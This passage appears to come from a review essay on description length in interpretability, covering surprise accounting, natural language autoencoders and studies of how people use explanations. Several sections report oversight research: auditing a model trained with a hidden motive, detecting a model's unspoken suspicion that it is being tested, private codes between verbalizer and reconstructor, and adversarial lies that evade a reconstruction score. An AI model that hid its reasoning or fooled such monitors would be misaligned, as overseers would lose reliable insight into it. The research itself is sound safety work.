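Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that MDL does not determine what the message should describe. SAEs are meant to give short descriptions of activations, and VPD short descriptions of the parameters that matter for an input. Researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation. Parameters are only a stand-in for it, because a matrix that takes few numbers to specify might still take part in a complicated calculation. Bushnaq and colleagues know of no general measure of how simple a component's computation is, and they have no reason to think that theirs is the best substitute.

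Their explanations also assume that the receiver has the original model. Their graphs show how strongly each subcomponent influences later ones, which helps a researcher follow the flow of information. But nobody can calculate the model's output from such a graph alone, and a program that had to reproduce the output would need much more information.

A short description of each input can also be worthless as a description of the whole model. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a decomposition with a separate component for every input in the dataset, each adjusted to give the right output. Explaining any single input would take only one component, but together the components would form a huge lookup table with no connection to how the model works, much like an SAE with one entry per text.

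VPD guards against this by testing the components that supposedly do not matter for an input. Removing any combination of them, fully or partly, should leave the output almost unchanged, even if an adversary chooses the combination. The lookup table fails this test because adding leftover pieces from other inputs would interfere with the output.

The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed only partly passes this test. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, the adversary changed the model's predictions by 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence. After 320 steps, the change was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues don't require complete protection, because each unused part of a network adds a little noise, and an adversary can select the parts whose noise adds up. A description that had to withstand every such attack would include parts that almost never matter.

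One proposal is to decide how much protection is enough by asking which parts people will realistically want to remove and which inputs they care about. The answer depends on the receiver's purpose. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology needs its knowledge of other subjects to survive that edit, while someone guarding against a deliberate attack may need protection from much rarer combinations.

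Bushnaq and colleagues also propose a way to serve several receivers with one decomposition. A future version could rank the subcomponents by how much each affects the output. A reader who wanted a short account would receive only the most important ones, and a reader who needed more accuracy would receive more. All of these accounts would still draw on the same subcomponents, even for readers who found them unfamiliar.

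### Counting the surprises in a circuit

Surprise accounting, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) used to check its explanations of the AlgZoo networks, adds up the coincidences that an explanation relies on and those it leaves unexplained:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

ARC's worked example is a small circuit that takes eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half, which each receive the same eight inputs and have seven AND or OR gates. A final gate combines the two halves. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

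Without an explanation, each output is like a coin toss that happened to come up TRUE, so the total is 256 bits. ARC then adds three observations, one at a time.

The final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes 1 bit, since the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the 256 outputs now take 256 × log2(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

Each place in the top half where a NOT gate could be has a matching place in the bottom half, making 15 pairs. In the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one of the two places has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both do or neither does. Describing this pattern takes 15 more bits. Given the pattern, the two halves are more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78.125% and reduces the surprise of the outputs to 91.17 bits.

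Also, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Noticing this takes 7 more bits for the seven pairs of gates. Together, the observations show that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of the two is always TRUE and no surprise remains.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
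| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR gate and NOT pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All three observations | 23 | 0 | 23 |

ARC made the circuit by choosing the top half at random, then copying and negating it. The circuit has no other pattern unless one arose by accident, so 23 bits is probably the lowest possible total.

Ordinary MDL would instead look for the shortest model of the 256 outputs, which is a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. This model describes the outputs perfectly but doesn't explain why the circuit being explained produces them. A lookup table is similar, and ARC accepts one as an explanation only if nothing else has a lower total.

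### A receiver who expects fewer NOT gates

The figure of 1 bit per observation assumes a population of circuits in which AND and OR gates are equally common and half of the possible places for a NOT gate have one. ARC calls such a population a reference class. Hilton acknowledges that the choice is somewhat arbitrary and calls this one obstacle to making surprise accounting precise. ARC would like to allow other reference classes, including subjective ones that may not match any exact set of probabilities.

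A reference class serves the same function as a receiver's prior, and it includes knowledge that isn't counted in the table. The receiver already expects two halves of the same shape with the same eight inputs. A receiver who expected any possible wiring would find that arrangement surprising too.

ARC did not calculate the totals for other receivers. If a receiver expects a NOT gate in only a quarter of the possible places, two corresponding places are the same with probability (1/4)² + (3/4)², or 0.625, and different with probability 0.375. Each of the seven pairs that are the same then takes 0.68 bits, and each of the eight that differ takes 1.42, so the NOT pattern takes 16.07 bits instead of 15. The surprise of the outputs does not change, because it depends on how the two halves match, not on how many NOT gates the receiver expected.

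| Explanation | NOT gates expected half the time | NOT gates expected a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 107.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR gate and NOT pattern | 107.17 | 108.24 |
| All three observations | 23 | 24.07 |

The second and third explanations change places, while the full explanation remains far ahead. On its own, the NOT pattern slightly reduces the total for ARC's receiver but increases it for the new receiver. The pattern becomes more useful for both receivers once the AND and OR pattern is included, because the full explanation needs both patterns. A search that added one observation at a time and stopped when the total rose could therefore find the full explanation for ARC's receiver but miss it for the new one.

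### How large a change reverses a ranking

The second and third explanations of ARC's circuit are only 0.08 bits apart, and they swap ranks if the receiver expects NOT gates in fewer than about 40% or more than about 60% of the possible places. The full explanation leads by 84 bits. It would fall behind the single observation about the OR gate only if the receiver expected a NOT gate in as few as about one place in 11,000. Such a receiver would be badly wrong about this circuit, which has at least eight NOT gates.

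A different change to the receiver can overturn even a large lead. Suppose the program that receives the explanation has a built-in option to run the circuit on all 256 inputs. One bit switches it on and no surprise remains, so the total is 1 bit instead of 23. As with the brute-force proof, this advantage holds only if the measure doesn't count computation.

The SAE loses its advantage in the same way. Its list of features is 3,971 bits shorter than the raw activation, and small changes in how the receiver encodes the features' strengths would not close that gap. Taking away the receiver's dictionary closes it for anyone who reads fewer than 34,000 tokens, and giving the receiver a copy of GPT-2 makes the plain text shorter than either the list or the raw activation. Changing what the receiver already has, or what it can compute, affects description length far more than changing what it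 expects.

Near ties affect an algorithm searching for an explanation more than a person comparing a few finished ones. VPD's grouping method starts with every subcomponent separate and merges one pair at a time until a single component is left, then returns to the point where merging stopped reducing the total. The weight α affects both the order of the merges and the stopping point, so a choice between receivers that hardly matters for any one pair could still change the final set of components.

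## Plain-language explanations: does a text that serves a model also serve a person?

The components that SAEs and VPD produce need names before a person can use them, and researchers usually write those names in English. Another model usually scores the text, so the receiver may not be a person, even though people can read English. A text that helps that model may be useless or misleading to a person.

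### Scoring a label with a simulator

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short labels for the neurons of GPT-2. To test a label, they gave it to a simulator, a language model that used the label to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token in new passages. The more closely these predictions tracked the neuron's real responses, the higher the label scored.

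The simulator is the receiver here, and a sender would have to correct its errors, so a label's score depends on the simulator as well as the neuron. A model that knows the term "copula verbs" would predict equally well from that label and from the list of eight words, but a weaker model that had rarely seen the term would predict better from the list. Changing the simulator could therefore change which label scores best for the same neuron.

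*Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?*, from the research group EleutherAI, tests the simulator on a harder task. The researchers approximated part of a language model with a larger set of neurons that are rarely active, and had an automated system write an explanation of each one. They then replaced these neurons with a simulator that predicted their activations from the explanations and the surrounding text. The rest of the network uses those predictions, so errors that hardly affect a correlation could still make the model's output worse.

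A low score can mean that the label is poor, that the simulator is weak, or that the neuron has no simple meaning. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI proposed in 2025 to remove the label from the test. In one version, a reader has to pick out the one passage that does not activate a feature from several that do. They gave similar tests to people, which is possible because the task does not depend on a model's probabilities. A good result shows that the reader can notice a pattern in the examples, but not that a short English phrase would convey the pattern to someone who had not seen them.

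### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a single activation, whereas a neuron's label describes what the neuron responds to in general. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

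The method uses three copies of one language model. The first is the target, which stays fixed and supplies the activations. The second, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one of the words in its prompt and writes a text about it. The third, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the text, without seeing the activation, and tries to rebuild the activation. The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

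FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction / average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always guessed the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Training begins with a warm start, because a plain copy of the model writes nonsense when it is given an activation in place of a word, an input it was never trained on. The researchers cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's text from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from Claude's text. Claude was given only the passages, not the activations, so its texts are guesses about what the activations contain. After this stage, the FVE is typically between 0.3 and 0.4.

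The next stage is reinforcement learning, which makes a model's better-rewarded attempts more likely. The verbalizer writes texts about an activation, and each text earns more reward the more closely the reconstructor reproduces the activation from it. The reconstructor trains on the same texts at the same time. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from the style it learned in the warm start. By the end of training, the NLAs in the paper reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8.

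### A limit on length instead of a price

Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on an explanation's errors and look for the least complex explanation within it. An NLA instead limits the text's length and minimizes its errors. The length limit is under 500 tokens for Anthropic's Claude NLAs and was 150 tokens in a later replication on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba.

Qwen2.5-7B has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so the limit of 150 tokens amounts to at most about 2,600 bits, and fewer for a receiver who expects fluent English. An activation in this model has 3,584 numbers. At an FVE of 0.70, if the remaining error is spread evenly over them, the text saves about 0.87 bits of correction per number, or 3,100 bits in total. The text would then save only about 500 bits more than its own maximum length. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so this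 is only a rough estimate.

A length limit also differs from a penalty per bit because it doesn't reward a text for being shorter than the limit. A 20-token text gets no more reward than a 150-token text that leads to the same reconstruction, although a person would rather read the short one. Dropping a useless sentence increases the verbalizer's reward only if something more useful takes its place.

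The reconstructor has a great deal of information that does not count toward the limit. It inherits what the target model learned in its lower layers, and it was trained on a huge number of texts by a single writer. GPT-2's activations took the fewest bits to send when the receiver had a copy of GPT-2, because the sender could then transmit just the input text. The reconstructor is almost such a receiver, so quoting the input is a good strategy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer sometimes quotes sentences word for word. It cannot always quote the whole passage, because passages can be longer than the limit.

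The reward doesn't require the text to be readable. In early experiments without the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some NLAs drift into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The garbled text worked better for the reconstructor but worse for any person, so the two receivers would rank the texts in opposite order. The warm start and the penalty are meant to prevent this by making the prior favor readable text, but the score still doesn't measure readability.

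A copy of the target may be a good choice of writer. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations (2025)* found that models have some privileged access to themselves. When researchers trained Qwen and Llama to explain the effects of removing parts of an input, Qwen was the better explainer overall, but each model explained itself better than it explained the other. This result concerns who should write an explanation, and the best writer's text may still suit one reader better than another.

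### What people have learned from the texts

The best evidence that people can use these texts comes from Anthropic's own safety checks. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such case, the NLA texts mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the question. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

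Other tests used checkable predictions. In one, Claude was writing a couplet and the NLA text suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references in the text to mouse references, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, with Claude ending the line in "mouse" or "house". This suggests that the text reflected something that affects Claude's behaviour.

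Most of the numerical evidence, however, comes from tests in which a model reads the texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five evaluations in which a model used NLA texts to recover facts that the researchers already knew. Scores rose during training, but sometimes only slightly. Accuracy on a classification test, for example, went from 83% to 86%. The researchers also concede that a model with the full input would probably do well on all five evaluations.

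Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder test, in which an auditor had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% with other tools. The auditor was a version of Claude and could read far more NLA texts than a person would, so its success is only indirect evidence about human readers.

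To measure how often Claude suspected that it was being tested without saying so, researchers had a model grade each NLA text for signs of this suspicion. Two of the researchers also graded 186 of the texts by hand, and they agreed with the model 97% of the time. Models and people can therefore take nearly the same meaning from a text, at least when the question is simple and they have a clear standard to apply. But the text can still be wrong even when they agree on what it means.

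### False details

NLA texts contain many false statements about the passage that produced the activation. In the couplet example, the text mentioned a phrase about wearing a white jacket, but the phrase was not in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a passage's theme were more reliable than those about its details. For the NLA trained on Claude Opus 4.6, a model judged 64% of claims about themes to be true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Even the false claims were usually related to the subject. For a passage on Korean history, the text named a historical source that fitted the period but did not appear in the passage.

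The reconstructor is only a weak check on such errors. Deleting a true claim from a text usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. Repetition was a better sign, since claims that recurred in the texts for neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the texts for recurring themes and look for independent evidence before relying on a specific claim.

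Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the verbalizer's choice of words carried hidden information. Paraphrasing the text, translating it into French or shuffling its bullet points reduced the FVE only slightly. Removing contradictory claims, or cutting the text to two or three sentences, reduced it a lot. They attribute this drop to the loss of information, which is reasonable, but an editor might make the same edits for a human reader, so a shorter text without contradictions may be better for a person and worse for the reconstructor.

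Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that FVE measures the wrong thing. A sentence can identify an activation while being false about it. Similarly, "the man drinking a martini" can direct a listener to the right guest at a party even if his glass contains water, but the listener then has a false belief about the drink. The reconstructor only has to find the activation, whereas a person reading the text will probably believe it.

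### Starting from false statements

In the summer of 2026, researchers tested how far an NLA's texts depend on the guesses in its warm start. They used Anthropic's published code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, changing little except what Claude wrote. They trained on 20,000 documents rather than Anthropic's 100,000, and their normal NLA reached an FVE of 0.70 instead of 0.75.

In the first experiment, they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to the end of each of Claude's texts. The verbalizer learned to add it to everything it wrote. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of the training. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it could not help the reconstructor tell them apart, and it used up some of the 150 tokens.

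Next, they asked Claude to weave a love of Carthage into its descriptions so that it would be hard to remove. The share of the verbalizer's texts that mentioned Carthage fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. By the end, 2 texts in 1,000 mentioned it, neither with affection, and one of those referred to Carthage College. The length limit removed words that carried no information about the activation, as a description-length rule should.

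The third experiment's result was less reassuring. The researchers asked Claude to identify the important features of each passage and then write something related but false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, later split the NLAs' texts into claims and judged whether each was true of the passage. The researchers call claims that are true of the passage "plausible", because nobody can check whether they are also true of what the model was computing.

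| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when the reconstructor reads Claude's own texts | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

By the rough conversion used above, correcting the reconstruction takes about 1,400 more bits with Claude's false texts than with its normal ones. After reinforcement learning, the two NLAs differ by only about 170 bits, out of more than 20,000 needed to correct either reconstruction, so their texts are nearly equally good for the reconstructor. Both texts are poor for a person who wants true statements about the passage, though one is about ten times better than the other.

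The first of the researchers' two hypotheses is that a few true statements account for most of the reconstruction. Even when Claude was told to lie, it almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last token matters far more to the reconstruction than the other paragraphs. An NLA that started from only that paragraph of Claude's texts reached an FVE of 0.67, which supports this hypothesis.

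The second hypothesis is that the false statements are informative because their errors follow a pattern. If passages about one subject tend to produce one kind of false claim, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the claim. A person who has not learned this association takes the claim literally and is misled. Both hypotheses could be true, and the experiments do not show how much each contributes.

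Another quick experiment supports the idea that very different texts can work for the same reconstructor. One of the researchers trained an NLA to quote the last 64 tokens of the passage instead of describing it. It never learned to quote accurately and wrote loose imitations of the passages, but it reached an FVE of 0.67 after reinforcement learning. For a passage about paleo recipes, it wrote a rambling paragraph about a paleo cookbook that ended with the passage's last token, "macaron".

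These results come from one small, fairly old model with little training data, and a language model did the judging. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more plausible claims than either NLA in the replication, although its FVE was lower, at 0.61. A larger model may write more truthful texts, but the comparison shows that a higher FVE does not reliably indicate a more truthful text.

### A false word and a true paraphrase

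*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites the false-start experiment as evidence that rewarding reconstruction does not remove false claims, and tests the idea more directly. A person overseeing a model has to choose between two accounts of the same activation, for example when deciding whether the model is being honest or only appears to be, but the reconstructor never has to make such a choice in training.

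Denamganaï used the reconstructor from a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B as the overseer. It rebuilt an activation from each of two texts and selected the text whose activation was closer to the real one. This overseer has advantages over the person it stands in for, because it can use all the regularities in the verbalizer's writing and has access to the real activation.

The reconstructor picked the right text in all 320 comparisons where the other text described an activation from a different conversation. When the two texts differed in a single claim, it picked the original 60.2% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval (47% to 73%) includes the 50% expected from guessing. In one such pair, the original text described a user asking about trademark compliance, and the other text replaced "trademark" with "copyright".

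The next table shows how much each change to the text increased the reconstruction's error on average. The error, measured as an angle, was about 22 degrees before any change.

| Change to the text | Increase in error |
|---|---|
| One claim altered, all other words kept | 0.06 degrees |
| Light paraphrase that keeps every claim | 1.78 degrees |
| Replaced by the text for another conversation | 23.86 degrees |

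The reconstructor therefore ranks a false text in familiar words above a faithful paraphrase. A person who needs to know whether the conversation was about trademarks or copyright would rank the paraphrase higher. In this reversal, unlike the one with garbled text, both texts are fluent and easy to read.

The 60.2% is hard to interpret because the experiment treats the verbalizer's original text as true, although most claims by NLAs for this model are false. If the claim changed in the rival text was already false, the reconstructor was choosing between two false accounts, so neither choice was right. This problem does not affect the comparison with the paraphrase, which depends only on how strongly the reconstructor responds to a change in wording and to a change in meaning.

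People, unlike the reconstructor, can also read the conversation, so they don't need an NLA to find out whether a user asked about trademarks. Denamganaï points out that a tool that reads activations can add something only where the conversation does not settle the answer, as with what a model intends. Researchers cannot easily check claims of that kind, and the experiment did not include any.

### Replacing the reconstructor

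If the verbalizer and reconstructor have developed conventions of their own, a different reader should get less from their texts. Denamganaï found little sign of a private vocabulary. When an outside model rewrote the texts without changing their meaning, the median change in the reconstruction was 2.1% of the distance to the text for another conversation. Shuffling the words changed it by 15.2%, so word order matters more than exact wording. But 5% of the rewrites changed the reconstruction by over 25%, and a human reader couldn't tell from the wording which ones these are.

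Denamganaï also describes a test by Audrey Anurin, who gave texts from one model's verbalizer to another model's reconstructor. The second reconstructor could use them, but the switch did the equivalent of undoing about 20–60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Anurin concluded that much of an NLA's success comes from common-sense summaries of the input, which would explain why a different reconstructor can use the texts at all. The part it cannot use may be specific to the first reconstructor or to the model that reconstructor was copied from.

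In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) built a small artificial setting using stories and market scenes made by filling the blanks in a template. Every fact was known, so Dingeto could check whether each word of an NLA's text was true. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, false words that the reconstruction depends on.

To confirm that the codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen this verbalizer's texts. Changing the word in a coded position made the reconstruction clearly worse in 53–89% of cases with the original reconstructor, but in only 8–23% with the independent one. True words remained useful to both. Testing with an independent reconstructor can therefore remove much of the credit that false wording receives with the original, although it does not show that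 the independent one would reconstruct better from the true word than from the false one.

The same audit found different results for the published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. This is a lower limit, because the test often misses claims that matter. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The reconstruction held up when the text was paraphrased but got much worse when Dingeto masked the content words. It therefore seems to depend on the general subject, and most of this NLA's specific claims look more like padding than a secret code.

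Dingeto's remedy changes the target model instead of the reader. During the target model's training, the method, RECAP, adds simple classifiers that reward the model for keeping chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the artificial setting, newly trained verbalizers then stated these facts correctly almost every time, for both kinds of reconstructor, and the codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, verbalizers stated the chosen facts correctly only 44–46% of the time, although an independent probe could read them well.

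An overseer can also check the text against the probe. Dingeto let an adversary edit the texts to include lies while keeping the reconstruction score high. The adversary avoided about 87% of the score's penalty for lying, but the probe still separated true claims from lies with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.51 without RECAP (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The approach works only for facts that someone chose in advance, so it loses the NLA's main attraction, its ability to reveal things nobody thought to ask about.

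### What a text adds for a given reader

An explanation can also be true and useful to a model without adding anything to what the reader already has. Hanjie Chen and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with REV, a score for free-text rationales, the sentences in which a person or model justifies an answer. A rationale such as "people cut paper with scissors, so the answer is scissors" mostly restates the question and the answer. REV applies V-information, the measure of what a limited receiver can use, to whatever the rationale adds to such a restatement:

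REV = log2 P(answer | restatement and rationale) − log2 P(answer | restatement)

A trained model supplies both probabilities. If it gives the answer a probability of 1/4 from the restatement alone and 1/2 when the rationale is added, the rationale is worth one bit. For a better-informed model that gives the answer 1/2 in both cases, the same rationale is worth nothing, and a different rationale, too technical for the first model, might score higher with that model. Chen and colleagues found REV consistent with human judgements of rationales, but a REV score always measures a rationale's worth to the model that supplies the probabilities.

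Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measure NLA texts in a similar way. Their reader is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which took no part in training the NLAs. It answers a question using the text for the right passage, then answers it again using the text for a very similar passage with a different answer. For example, the two passages might be "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", which use the same words. A text that only mentions the loan of a book doesn't help the reader answer who lent it.

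The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the reader gives the right answer in the two cases. It was about 0.9 to 1.6 bits after the warm start and rose to between 1.7 and 3.5 bits within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. The texts therefore became more informative for an independent reader, which supports Anthropic's finding. But part of the score can come from the wrong text misleading the reader, so it doesn't measure only how much the right text helps.

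A second judge, which did see the passage, checked each claim. It found 76–93% of the claims unsupported or false in the four NLAs that Anthropic published for open models. For Qwen2.5-7B it found 92.6%, close to the 92.4% implied by the false-start replication, which used a different judge. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, false claims and writing defects increased as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims, so the increase may depend on the model or the judge, but neither group found that training reduced the rate.

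Both judges are copies of DeepSeek, but they reach opposite verdicts on the same training because only one has the passage. A vivid false detail that points to the right subject helps the judge without the passage. When the judge has the passage, the subject is already clear, so the detail is only an error. Someone auditing a model usually has the passage too, and so is more like the second judge.

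### A reader who can keep several possibilities in mind

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the kind of receiver that the FVE assumes. The reconstructor has to return a single activation, so its best guess is an average of the possibilities. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a text describes it as horizontal. The text rules out half the possibilities, so it provides exactly one bit of information. But left and right average to zero, as do all four directions, so the best guess does not improve and the text receives no reward.

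Their alternative, Flow-NLA, has a reconstructor that can represent several possibilities at once. It receives the text and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and tries to remove the noise. If the noisy activation could have been either "left" or "up", the word "horizontal" shows that it was "left". Adding up the errors over many levels of noise gives an approximate bound on the probability of the activation given the text. Since a probability corresponds to a code length, this reward is closer to a true description length than the FVE is, and it credits the text in the example with approximately the full bit of information it carries.

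Changing the receiver changed the texts. The table compares the NLAs that Anthropic published, standard NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained, and Flow-NLAs. The behaviour score measures how accurately one can predict from the text whether the target model will answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

| Target and method | Behaviour score | Unsupported or false claims | Writing defects per text |
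|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, published | 82.7 | 92.6% | 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 74.9 | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 72.9 | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, published | 83.4 | 83.1% | 1.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B, standard | 82.4 | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 84.8 | 60.8% | 0.89 |

For Gemma, Flow-NLA is best in every column. For Qwen, the published NLA is the better choice for a reader who only wants to predict refusals, even though over 90% of its claims fail the check. Flow-NLA is better for a reader who intends to believe individual claims, but those claims still need checking because about seven in ten are unsupported or false.

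Lek and colleagues do not claim that their reward favours the truth, only that it captures information that the FVE misses. A supporter of NLAs could add that better rewards and larger models may continue to reduce the errors. But Lek and colleagues used a model for every judgement of usefulness, accuracy and style, just as Denamganaï used a reconstructor in place of the human overseer. The experiments show that a text's rank can change when a different model reads it, or when the same model receives more information. They do not show which of these models, if any, would rank the texts as a person would.

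## Human readers: do experts and laypeople need different explanations?

Psychologists and computer scientists have tested many kinds of explanation on people, though they usually count words, lines or concepts instead of bits. Some experiments measure which explanation people prefer, others what people can predict with it, and others how much they trust the system afterwards. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, people might prefer short explanations but not make better predictions from them.

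### Which rules seem plausible

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) distinguishes three senses in which a model can be interpretable. It is syntactically interpretable if a person can understand it well enough to apply it, epistemically interpretable if it agrees with what the person already knows, and pragmatically interpretable if it serves the person's purpose. A rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even ones is easy to apply but conflicts with what people know about weather. "Tomorrow will be about as warm as today" is easy to apply and agrees with experience, but few people would accept it as an explanation of a forecast.

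Counting words captures only part of the syntactic sense. A code based on the reader's prior would also capture some of the epistemic sense, because a surprising rule takes more bits. The rule about odd and even days is short in words, but it takes about 20 bits for a reader who gives it a probability of one in a million.

Programs that learn rules from data usually favour short ones, and some use MDL to choose them. To find out whether people share this preference, Fürnkranz and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered similar numbers of cases, and asked which was more plausible. In one pair, the short rule called a mushroom edible if it smelled of anise, while the long rule listed four properties, including broad gills and a brown spore print. A positive correlation in the table means the workers tended to find the longer rule more plausible.

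| Subject of the rules | Rule pairs | Judgments | Correlation of length with plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Edible and poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

The 258 workers preferred longer rules about cities and mushrooms. For the other two topics, the correlation between rule length and preference was too small to distinguish from zero.

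Part of the preference came from misreading "and". In ordinary English, "he invited friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other, so adding a condition with "and" can seem to widen a rule when it narrows it. When the researchers admitted only workers who passed a test on this point, the correlation disappeared for cities (−0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28).

Another experiment showed people how many films each film rule covered and what percentage it got right. They then preferred rules with higher percentages, but the number of films made no difference, even though a percentage based on 995 films is more reliable than one based on 55.

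Fürnkranz and colleagues relate their results to an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. After reading about Linda, an outspoken former student activist, 85% of participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Plausibility ratings can violate the rules of probability in this way, so researchers cannot simply convert them into code lengths. The rule experiments also covered subjects that workers could follow but not check, and nobody had to apply the rules to new cases.

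### How quickly people can use an explanation

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, directly tested how people use explanations. The explanations were decision sets about which foods or medicines would suit particular aliens. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge, and an on-screen dictionary defined every category. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or decided whether a change in the alien's situation would alter it. Of the 900 people recruited, 367 passed the practice questions and met the other conditions for the analysis.

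The table gives the estimated change in response time for correct answers.

| Change to the explanation | Foods, in seconds | Medicines, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more item in each rule's output | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concepts written out in full instead of named | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +0.9 | +1.9 |

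Longer explanations generally took readers more time, but how much more depended on what made them longer. A new concept added about five times as many seconds as a new line, and repetition had no statistically significant effect. One likely reason is that readers could skip lines that did not apply to the alien they were asked about, but had to work through every new concept to reach the answer. Description length counts the whole message, including parts that a particular reader can skip.

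Lage and colleagues had expected names for concepts to save time, but people were faster when each concept was written out wherever it occurred. They suggest that the definitions may have made the explanation harder to scan. Each named concept appeared only twice. Naming it removes one of two copies of the definition but adds three copies of the name, so it barely shortens the text unless the definition is long. In the copula example, the technical term saved bits only when it was used more than five times. So the result is weak evidence against names that readers will use many times.

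None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed. Satisfaction mostly tracked response time, which may be partly because crowd workers who finish sooner earn more per hour.

### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model multiplied features such as floor area by fixed weights and added up the results. Participants saw a version with either two or eight features, with the weights either shown or hidden. Everyone saw the same apartments and, except for one unusual apartment, the same predictions, so only the presentation differed.

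Participants first guessed what the model would predict, much as a simulator does with a neuron's label. The size of their errors is a human counterpart of the correction term in the two-part code. Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model made the smallest errors. Those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model made the largest, larger than people who saw no weights and had to learn from examples. A computer with the same eight weights would need no corrections, so how well the formula works as an explanation depends on the receiver.

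Better prediction did not change how people used the model. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the simple formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw eight features and no weights. All the groups would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's prediction.

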